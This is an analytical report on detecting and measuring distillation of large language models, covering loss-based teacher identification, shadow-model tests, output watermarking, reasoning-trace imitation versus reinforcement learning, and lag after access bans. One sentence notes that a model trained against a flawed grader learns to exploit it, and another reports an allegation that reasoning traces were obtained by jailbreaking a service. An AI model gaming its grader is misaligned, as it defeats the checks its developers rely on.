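A better test has to distinguish between what a model learned from a particular teacher and what nearly every model learns. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the suspected model with an earlier model from the same developer. Most of the researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, but one works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.

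They collect a candidate teacher's answer $y$ to a question $x$ and calculate how predictable a model $M$ makes that answer. The measure is the loss $\ell_M(x,y)$, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that $M$ gives to each token. A lower loss means that $M$ would have been more likely to write the answer itself. With $S$ for the suspect and $R$ for its predecessor, the score is

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

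Suppose the suspect has a loss of 0.7 on GPT's answers and 0.9 on Claude's, and its predecessor had losses of 0.8 and 1.3. The score is the drop in loss between the two versions, which is 0.1 for GPT and 0.4 for Claude. Claude is therefore the likelier teacher, even though the suspect has a lower loss on GPT's answers, because the predecessor could already predict those well. The calculation needs the suspect's probabilities, which anyone can get if its weights are open.

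Rawat and colleagues first tried the method on small students they had trained themselves, mostly on about 1,000 answers from one of three open teachers. They kept the 19 students that had improved, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all of them. Using loss without the predecessor, they identified the right teacher for 29 per cent of the students taught by Llama 3.3 and for none of the others. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven released models whose developers were known to have trained them on R1's text.

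An accuser has a harder problem, because the real teacher may not be on the list. The researchers therefore required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, which they set using cases where they knew the answer. They then removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the method accused another model. It made no false accusations in 19 trials when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When that teacher was new to the method, it made 5, an error rate that would make it hard for a government to justify sanctions based on the test.

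The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method is weakest for the teachers at the centre of the dispute.

Rawat and colleagues also examined released models whose training data is not public. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with a preview from November 2024, the best match was R1. R1 came out between the two, so the result is plausible, and DeepSeek had made R1 freely available.

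For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. o1's ranking seems to contradict DeepSeek's denial that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. But the researchers had to use a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the predecessor, so the score reflects everything DeepSeek changed between that model and R1, including any AI-written web text in the base model's training.

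The researchers found another possible sign of training on o1 in the unusual number of special characters that o1 writes. They replaced those characters with plain codes and measured how much a model's loss rose relative to its predecessor's. The rise was 0.06 to 0.07 for four models they had trained on o1's text, and 0.94 for R1. Because R1's rise was more than ten times what known distillation produced, other explanations, such as a poor choice of predecessor, are hard to dismiss.

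The results for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's own open-weight model, are a good reason for caution, because taken literally they would mean that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese rivals' models. Of the candidates, R1 and the QwQ preview matched it best, well ahead of o1. The researchers suggest instead that all of these models may share some influence from o1, and they had no better predecessor for GPT-OSS than GPT-2 XL, from 2019. They call the findings on released models preliminary. They did not test Kimi, GLM, MiniMax or the Qwen models that Anthropic says Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning.

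### Estimating the chance of a false accusation

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, designed a test for whether a suspect model was distilled from a particular teacher model. They train many "shadow" models, some with the teacher and some without, and see which group the suspect resembles. The test gives the probability that a model whose developer never used the teacher would show a match as strong as the suspect's.

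In their experiment the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B and the suspects were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They took 500 questions that had reference answers and collected Qwen's reasoning for each. Then they fine-tuned 50 copies of the Llama model on Qwen's reasoning and another 50 on the reference answers, giving each copy a random half of the questions. For every question $i$ they measured how well each copy predicted Qwen's reasoning. This gave them one bell curve of values for the distilled copies and another for the independent ones. If the suspect's value is $g_i$, the evidence from that question is

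$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

A single question says very little, because the two curves overlap heavily. Chen and Du therefore add up $\lambda_i$ over all 500 questions and count how many of the $M$ independent copies reach a total at least as high as the suspect's:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such copies}}{M + 1}$$

With 50 independent copies, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. In a smaller trial with 20 copies of each kind, it still flagged suspects trained on paraphrases of Qwen's reasoning, although their totals had fallen between those of the two groups.

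The method would be hard to use on Kimi K3. Chen and Du acknowledge that an auditor has to pay for the shadow models, know some of the questions the suspect model was trained on, and train the shadow models in the same way. Anthropic might be able to supply the questions from the accounts it attributes to Moonshot, but it doesn't know Moonshot's training procedure, and training even a few dozen versions of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would be very expensive.

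The choice of independent models is another difficulty. Chen and Du fine-tuned theirs without any AI reasoning. A real lab that avoided Claude would probably have trained on reasoning from R1, Qwen or its own older models, which may resemble Claude's reasoning more than a reference answer does. Without shadow models trained on such text, the test could misidentify the teacher.

Testing a model against many teachers raises the risk of a false match. The American agencies named a dozen teachers for DeepSeek. If an innocent company faced twelve independent tests, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 22 per cent.

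### Marking the text in advance

A provider can make detection easier by hiding a statistical mark in everything its model writes. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes with the preceding tokens. The provider biases its model towards green tokens. Another model trained on the text picks up a weaker form of the same bias, which someone with the key can measure.

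Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, used a scheme in which half the tokens are green. If a student chooses green tokens at a rate $g$ over $n$ different contexts, the probability of a rate that high by chance is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g - 0.5)^2\right)$$

A rate of 52 per cent over 1,000 contexts gives a p-value of at most 0.45, which is too weak to count as evidence. The same rate over 10,000 contexts gives at most 0.0003, so a provider can detect a very slight preference if it can ask the model enough questions.

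The nudge makes the teacher's answers worse, so Xu and colleagues tried to get a stronger mark for the same loss of quality. They used a small stand-in for the unknown student and favoured green tokens to which the stand-in already assigned high probability, since a student learns these most readily. On school mathematics, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. At one strong setting, though, the teacher still solved only 52 per cent of the problems, which paying customers would not accept. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the traffic they suspect. A distiller would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and in the experiments the evidence weakened as the marked share fell.

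Other schemes use the key to choose between tokens without changing their overall probabilities, so quality doesn't suffer. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for traces of such a scheme in students. They collect a suspect's answers and calculate how training on them would change a small separate model. They remove the changes that answers from unmarked models also produce. Then they compare what is left with the effects of teacher text marked with the real key and text marked with decoy keys that the provider never used. If the real key matches better than 999 decoys, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

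At that error rate they detected 79 per cent of the students when the mark depended on the shortest run of preceding tokens, and 45 per cent when it depended on the longest. The previous best method detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Detection still worked after the student had been compressed or trained with reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text could weaken it. The students had at most 8.2 billion parameters and had mainly learned mathematics, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a model over 300 times larger that had learned from several teachers.

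Anthropic has already begun marking its models' output. *How Claude marks AI generated content* says that models launched since 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, partly to meet legal transparency requirements. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report took place between March and July and involved older models, so the marks can't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable or Alibaba trained Qwen 3.7 on Opus. They could help assess accusations about later models.

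### Teachers of teachers

Even a reliable match with Claude would not show that the developer had used Claude directly, because Claude's influence could have come through other models or datasets. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the ancestry of four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3, through papers, code and dataset descriptions. They verified 1,060 links and found chains up to eight steps long. The models' developers had not known about some of these links.

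DR Tulu, a research model from Ai2, has an indirect link to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The main paper on DR Tulu names OpenAI's models as the source of its training data, but an appendix mentions examples from another Ai2 system whose code uses Claude by default. A detector that found Claude's influence in DR Tulu could therefore be right even though nobody had set out to distil Claude for it. A Chinese lab could inherit Claude's influence in the same way from a public dataset and sincerely deny having distilled Claude.

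Marks don't remove this problem, because as people post text from newly marked Claude models on the web, anyone who collects web pages will collect the mark too. That might explain a faint mark in a finished model, but a very strong one would be hard to explain that way. If one model writes an answer and another rewrites it before it is used for training, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

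### Use and contribution

If Anthropic detected its mark in the next Kimi and could rule out these indirect routes, it would have good evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. That evidence would matter in a contract dispute or a sanctions case, but it would not show how much of Kimi's ability came from those outputs.

Rawat and colleagues could identify the right teacher after a student had trained on just 32 examples. They also identified the right teacher both for a student that had improved from 32.6 to 34.0 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and for one that had improved from 39.8 to 53.4. When they had to decide whether any listed model was the teacher, they missed six of Llama 3.3's seven students, at least one of which had gained 6 points or more on the same problems. The strength of a match therefore doesn't establish how much a student gained.

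Chang and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. If the mark survives that stage, a model that learned most of its skill from its own attempts will test positive just like one that learned nearly everything from its teacher. Xu and colleagues found that the strength of the mark is related to the share of the fine-tuning text that came from the provider's model, so a provider might use it to estimate that share. But the estimate wouldn't show how much of the new model's ability came from that text.

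These tests can also miss help that mattered. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that using a model to filter data or judge answers leaves little or no trace in the finished weights. If Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude for grading, as Anthropic says, that help may have saved them months of work without being detectable in GLM or Xiaomi's models.

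## Which abilities can be copied and which must be trained

Outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3 without Claude's outputs, but researchers have tested smaller models before and after training on a teacher model's outputs. The gains vary enormously by ability. A student model can learn some skills from a thousand examples in half an hour, but its factual knowledge hardly improves no matter how many of the teacher's conversations it trains on.

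### Copying ChatGPT

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the results were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on almost 90,000 conversations and answers, most of which people had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which answers were ChatGPT's rated about 70 per cent of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

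On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the students did no better than before training and sometimes did worse, and adding more of ChatGPT's text didn't help. The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When the researchers asked how one family of algorithms improves on another, their best student gave a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. The crowd workers were not experts and probably missed such errors.

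Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test. Student models trained on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The team concluded that a developer can copy a specific behaviour fairly easily, but would need either a far better base model or a dataset approaching the size of a pretraining corpus to match ChatGPT broadly.

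### What reasoning traces changed

Most of the ChatGPT answers in that study gave conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them. A student model that learns from such an answer that Canberra is Australia's capital has learned one fact, which won't help it with the next question. A reasoning trace shows the method the teacher model used, such as trying a special case, finding a contradiction, going back and checking the result. The student can use the same steps on problems it has never seen.

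*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Shanghai Jiao Tong study from November 2024, was an early test of this. The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba mathematics model on tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 series. The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and o1-preview solved 12. The researchers describe this in their title as surpassing o1-preview, but a lead of one problem means very little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was actually o1-mini, which solved 21. OpenAI hid o1-mini's reasoning, so the researchers prompted the model to expand the summaries it did show.

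The 5,000 answers that Reuters described come from a second experiment in the same paper, in which Huang and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics would change how a general model handles other subjects. This time the student was a general-purpose Qwen model, and the solutions it trained on contained reflection and self-correction. Its ratings on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its factual accuracy did not rise on any of three tests, and on one Chinese test it fell from 69.1 to 62.7. The training extended the habit of thinking at length beyond mathematics but did not add knowledge, much as in the ChatGPT experiments.

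Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that reasoning can be distilled with few examples. They started with 59,000 questions and collected a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They removed questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. Its score on the AIME 2024 maths exam rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 for Gemini. Training on all 59,000 was not much better, while training on 1,000 chosen at random was much worse.

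Only 53.6 per cent of the Gemini traces reached the right answer, so the student can't have learned mainly which answers are correct. More likely it learned to work for longer and check its work, using mathematics it had learned in Alibaba's pretraining. If so, the traces drew out an ability the student mostly had already, and traces from another competent reasoning model could have done the same.

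The team also raised the student's AIME score to 56.7 by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to finish, which made it reconsider. They presented this as reproducing o1's ability to do better the longer it thinks. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that the resemblance is largely superficial, because most of the upward curve comes from cutting the student's reasoning short, which lowers its scores at shorter thinking times. Models such as R1 learned during reinforcement learning to use extra thinking to exceed their earlier best scores. The student did score higher with "Wait", but it had not learned to make good use of unlimited time.

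### DeepSeek's experiments

DeepSeek tried the opposite approach with R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. At each step of reinforcement learning the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and a program rewarded correct answers in the required layout. DeepSeek's GRPO method converts the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$ for one question into a score for each attempt:

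$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right attempts score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, none differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

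After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model had started writing much longer solutions, checking them and trying alternatives, although it had no examples to copy. But its solutions were hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and often ignored instructions.

DeepSeek dealt with this by making a few thousand cold-start examples for a new model, R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team took correct and legible solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the rest to match. R1 then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, with a large round of supervised fine-tuning between them.

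| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

Imitating a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0. That is about 70 per cent of the gain R1-Zero made over millions of attempts, so even inside one company, copying took far less training than discovery. But it hardly raised the final scores of R1, which finished 2 points above R1-Zero on AIME and 4 below it on GPQA. In mathematics and science, the examples mainly made the model pleasant to use, which is DeepSeek's main stated reason for making them.

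R1-Zero may still have had some help from OpenAI's models, because the web text used to pretrain V3-Base included their answers. To see whether reinforcement learning works without such help, DeepSeek repeated it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's tuned version. This gain can't have come from o1's reasoning, although Alibaba might have used text from earlier models, and it was much smaller than R1-Zero's. In early trials on other small models, DeepSeek had seen no meaningful improvement, and it concluded that this kind of training needs a large and capable base model.

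Small models did far better when they learned from a teacher model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six of them, without reinforcement learning, on the same 800,000 examples (about 4.3 billion tokens) it had used for R1. Three quarters of the examples were mathematics or code, and DeepSeek kept only the reasoning that had led to correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
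| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Size mattered least on MATH-500, an easier test, where even the 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of R1.

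DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, then compared the result with the student of the same size. The table includes s1, without its "Wait" trick, because Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 model of that size.

| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
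|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 traces from Gemini (s1) | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Less than half an hour of training by imitation matched the result of the whole reinforcement learning run. The comparison slightly favors s1, which started from a version that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Scores are also coarse, since one AIME problem is worth more than 3 points. The advantage of the 800,000 examples is too big for these factors to explain.

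DeepSeek concluded that distilling a strong model into a small one works very well, whereas a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse than a distilled one. But it also concluded that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

The first conclusion implies that a teacher is nearly indispensable for a developer of small models. It applies much less to Moonshot or Alibaba, whose best models are large. V3-Base reached 77.9 on AIME without a teacher, higher than any student in the table. A lab with a base model like that can use reinforcement learning to make its own teacher, as DeepSeek did, and then distil that teacher into smaller models. DeepSeek did not test whether V3-Base would have scored higher, or reached the same score sooner, with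 help from a stronger model.

R1 also improved least on tasks where reinforcement learning was hardest to set up. DeepSeek used little of it on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0 for V3. For writing, DeepSeek had no reliable checker. A model trained for long against a flawed grader will learn to exploit it, so DeepSeek kept that part of the training short. Examples from a teacher model are more attractive when checking is slow or unreliable, which may partly explain why later distillation campaigns concentrated on software and agents.

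### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The argument for dependence would be much stronger if reinforcement learning could only improve abilities a model already has. The main evidence that this is so comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a Tsinghua study that gave models many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate to one in two, the model does far better on a normal test, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, which is what the study measures, rises only slightly.

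The researchers found that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. In one run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it was already likely to write them. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that most of it was valid, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

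By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. If only distillation adds new ways of reasoning, a follower lab that loses access to its teacher model can still make its own model more consistent but will struggle to teach it anything new.

This finding is hard to apply to large labs. The teacher in the comparison was R1, which DeepSeek had produced by reinforcement learning on V3-Base. If reinforcement learning adds nothing new, R1's ways of reasoning were already in V3-Base, and distillation only moved them from a large base model to a small one. A lab that has pretrained its own large model would already have them. It would need an American teacher only for abilities that American base models have and its own lacks. The comparison was also uneven because the study used models released by other groups,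 which differed in their training data and amount of training.

Reinforcement learning could turn a useless agent into a useful one just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would finish about 0.5 per cent of such tasks. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish about 60 per cent.

Nvidia's researchers responded to doubts about reinforcement learning by running it for longer. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), they trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model for about 16,000 chip-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Long runs often stall because the model stops exploring beyond a few answers. To prevent this, the team penalised the model for straying too far from an earlier copy of itself, and replaced that copy with a newer one whenever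 progress slowed. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

Logic made up little more than 1 per cent of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so the student model seems to have gained most from reinforcement learning in the area where it had the fewest examples to imitate. However, these are first-attempt scores, and the Tsinghua researchers never denied that reinforcement learning improves those. The model had also been trained on R1's outputs first, so its gains can't show what reinforcement learning would do without a teacher model.

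Other results are mixed. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned by imitation improved from 55 to 62 per cent on AIME 2024 within 500 training steps of being allowed to reason at greater length, then levelled off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the Tsinghua conclusion, arguing that a model can go beyond the abilities of its base model if its training follows a curriculum. That is plausible, since practice on easier problems can give a model some chance of solving a hard problem that it previously had no chance of solving, and GRPO needs only occasional successes to learn from. The Tsinghua team left open whether much larger runs, or training in which a model interacts with an environment, would change the result. Frontier labs now do both, at a scale far beyond any of these experiments,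 and publish little about what they find.

### A teacher's attempts and the student's own

A model learns different things from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than from a teacher's. In supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens. When it works alone, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. A strong teacher seldom makes those mistakes, so its solutions rarely show how to recover from them.

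When a student model trained on a teacher's solutions attempts a long task, one wrong step can put it in a situation that none of its examples covered. If the chance of this is 2 per cent at each step, the student has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 steps without it happening. In a short answer, the problem may not matter. Reinforcement learning trains the model in the situations it actually gets into, but it gives only one reward for a whole attempt, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas the student can learn from every token of a teacher's solution.

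Some researchers combine the two by having the student make the attempts while the teacher comments on them. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) applies this to software repair and online research, with up to 150 turns per task. It uses four groups of processors: one only runs the teacher, two generate the student's attempts, and one updates the student. A developer using Claude as the teacher would need access to it throughout the run. Supervised fine-tuning requires less access, because the developer can save the teacher's text and train on it after the provider has closed the account.

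### Long agent tasks

A model can be very good at contest mathematics and very poor at agent work. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, solved about 75 per cent of the problems in AIME 2025 but completed only 7 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps for a user. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested whether such a model can learn agent work from a closed teacher model that hides its reasoning.

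The teacher model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In one version, the students trained only on Luna's actions, such as commands and calls to apps, with the reasoning left blank. In the other, they also trained on the short reasoning summaries that OpenAI sends to customers. To preserve the students' existing abilities, the researchers mixed in answers the students had generated before training. During the tests, each student generated its own reasoning before acting.

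| Model | AppWorld tasks completed | AppWorld scenarios with every task completed | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Trained on actions | 35.1 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Trained on actions and summaries | 48.2 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Trained on actions | 44.4 | 19.0 | 27.8 |
| Trained on actions and summaries | 59.1 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
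| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3 | 82.1 | 88.2 |

The AppWorld students learned from 4,218 exchanges, about a hundredth of the smallest campaign Anthropic counted in September. A lab therefore doesn't need millions of exchanges to get a first version of an agent skill. The AppWorld students were trained and tested on the same apps, which made the transfer easier. For SWE-bench, the researchers excluded every test project from the training data, and the students still improved a great deal.

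The student models remained far behind Luna, their teacher, especially in reliability. The larger student completed about two thirds as many AppWorld tasks as Luna but only two fifths as many scenarios, which require success on every task in a related group. On SWE-bench, it scored less than half as high as Luna.

Hiding the reasoning gave the teacher's provider little protection. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, whose reasoning they could read, to measure what a student loses without the full traces. The smaller student scored 15.1 on SWE-bench after training on actions and summaries, but only 3.9 after training on the full reasoning. The larger student did about equally well either way. A small model may be unable to reproduce a strong model's long reasoning, and training on summaries doesn't require it to.

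The same experiment is some of the best evidence that a stronger teacher helps. Trained on equal numbers of AppWorld runs, the larger student scored 59.1 with Luna as its teacher and 29.8 with Qwen3.6-27B. Lambert's failure to improve on an old open teacher was in mathematics and similar reasoning, and may not carry over to agents. But Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized model that completes only 61 per cent of the AppWorld tasks itself. A lab cut off from OpenAI would turn to the largest open models, which the experiment did not test.

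Larger collections of open agent transcripts already exist. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) provides more than 200,000 in nine programming languages, with MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B as teachers. Student models trained on them reached 61.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 36.8 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and the paper warns that the students probably inherit their teachers' errors. If Anthropic's accusations are right, some of what the students learned from these two teachers may have originally come from Claude.

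Whole software projects are harder to imitate than single repairs. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) argues that ordinary distillation fails to teach a model to divide up a large job, stay consistent over a long time and refine its work. This argument favours the paper's own alternative, which builds training tasks from the real history of software projects, linking up to five successive changes. *MindForge* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for distillation, using a strong teacher's attempts to rebuild command-line programs without seeing the source code. Training on these attempts raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 38.0 to 49.5 per cent on ProgramBench, a test of the same kind of work, and improved its results on other software tests. The student also worked for longer than before, and fewer of its commands failed, which suggests that distillation can teach some of the persistence that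 *daVinci-Agency* says it cannot.

### What transfers cheaply

A student model seems to learn a skill from relatively few examples when it already has most of what the skill requires. Qwen's pretraining had covered plenty of mathematics, so 1,000 traces were enough to teach it to use that knowledge. Qwen3-4B could already reason and write code, and needed only a few thousand exchanges to start using apps competently. A lab with a strong base model can probably copy a frontier model's style, its approach to checkable problems and the basic routines of an agent in the same way. These are largely the skills that Anthropic and the American agencies say the Chinese labs targeted.

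Knowledge is hard to copy because a student model has to be trained on each fact, or on something that implies it. The ChatGPT imitators learned facts only when their training questions closely matched the test, and the Shanghai student learned no facts that the tests could detect. A follower gets most of its model's knowledge from pretraining on its own data. AsiaOne similarly reports that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

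The gap between Luna and its students suggests that reliability over many steps also transfers poorly from a modest number of examples. Larger collections of transcripts would narrow the gap, but closing it probably requires training a model extensively on its own attempts. That takes realistic tasks, dependable checks of the results and a lot of computing power.

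## Whether followers slow down when they lose access to a model

American labs have restricted access to their models several times since 2024 by hiding the models' reasoning, banning customers or declining to sell a model at all. These restrictions can help show how much losing access to Claude would slow Alibaba or DeepSeek, which experiments on small student models can't. If followers need new outputs to keep up their pace, their lag behind the frontier should have grown after each restriction. If it didn't grow, either they could do without the outputs or they still got hold of them, and outsiders often can't tell which.

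### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces when it released the model in September 2024. Alibaba still released a preview of QwQ two months later, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. This suggests that followers didn't need a frontier model's reasoning traces to build reasoning models of their own. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and guesses, much more speculatively, that o1's took ten times as many.

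According to Interconnects, OpenAI's explanation was that DeepSeek had got the traces anyway by jailbreaking the service. DeepSeek denied it, and the tests of R1's probabilities described earlier are inconclusive. R1-Zero is better evidence about whether DeepSeek needed the traces, because it reached most of R1's mathematical ability without any worked examples. But OpenAI had hidden only how o1 reasoned. Every other lab could still learn from the release that training a model to think at length was worth the money, and a follower that had lacked only this knowledge would have moved as fast as DeepSeek did. So the episode is evidence that followers don't depend on traces, but it is little evidence about whether they depend on the leaders' example.

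Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning traces and later hid them, which Lambert attributes to a fear of distillation. Researchers who had used those traces, as Muennighoff and colleagues had for s1, lost a source. They had good replacements in DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose traces were freely available. Google's decision might have hurt followers if every other developer had hidden its traces too.

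### Bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already sold nothing in China, barred majority-Chinese-owned companies worldwide from using its services. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distilling American models and the bans worked, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened after each ban.

The gap between US and Chinese models narrowed after the first ban. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the US lead, charts the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9, and Tang Jie of Zhipu, whom Epoch AI quotes, said the gap might really be widening. But Anthropic's ban was only two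 months old in November, too recent to explain much of the growth. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

Two government institutes measure the lag in months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives many models the same tasks and estimates an ability score for each, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $b$ on that scale, the probability $p$ of success follows

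$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(\theta - b)/400}$$

A 400-point increase in ability, $\theta$, would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2. The lag is the time between the first frontier model reaching a given $\theta$ and the first follower reaching it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek had given a lag of three to six months. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

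The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has figures from before and after Anthropic's ban, though only for cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 10 months, and the best two open models of early and mid-2026 trailed it by 4 to 7 months. Moonshot still released Kimi K2 Thinking two months after the ban, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones.

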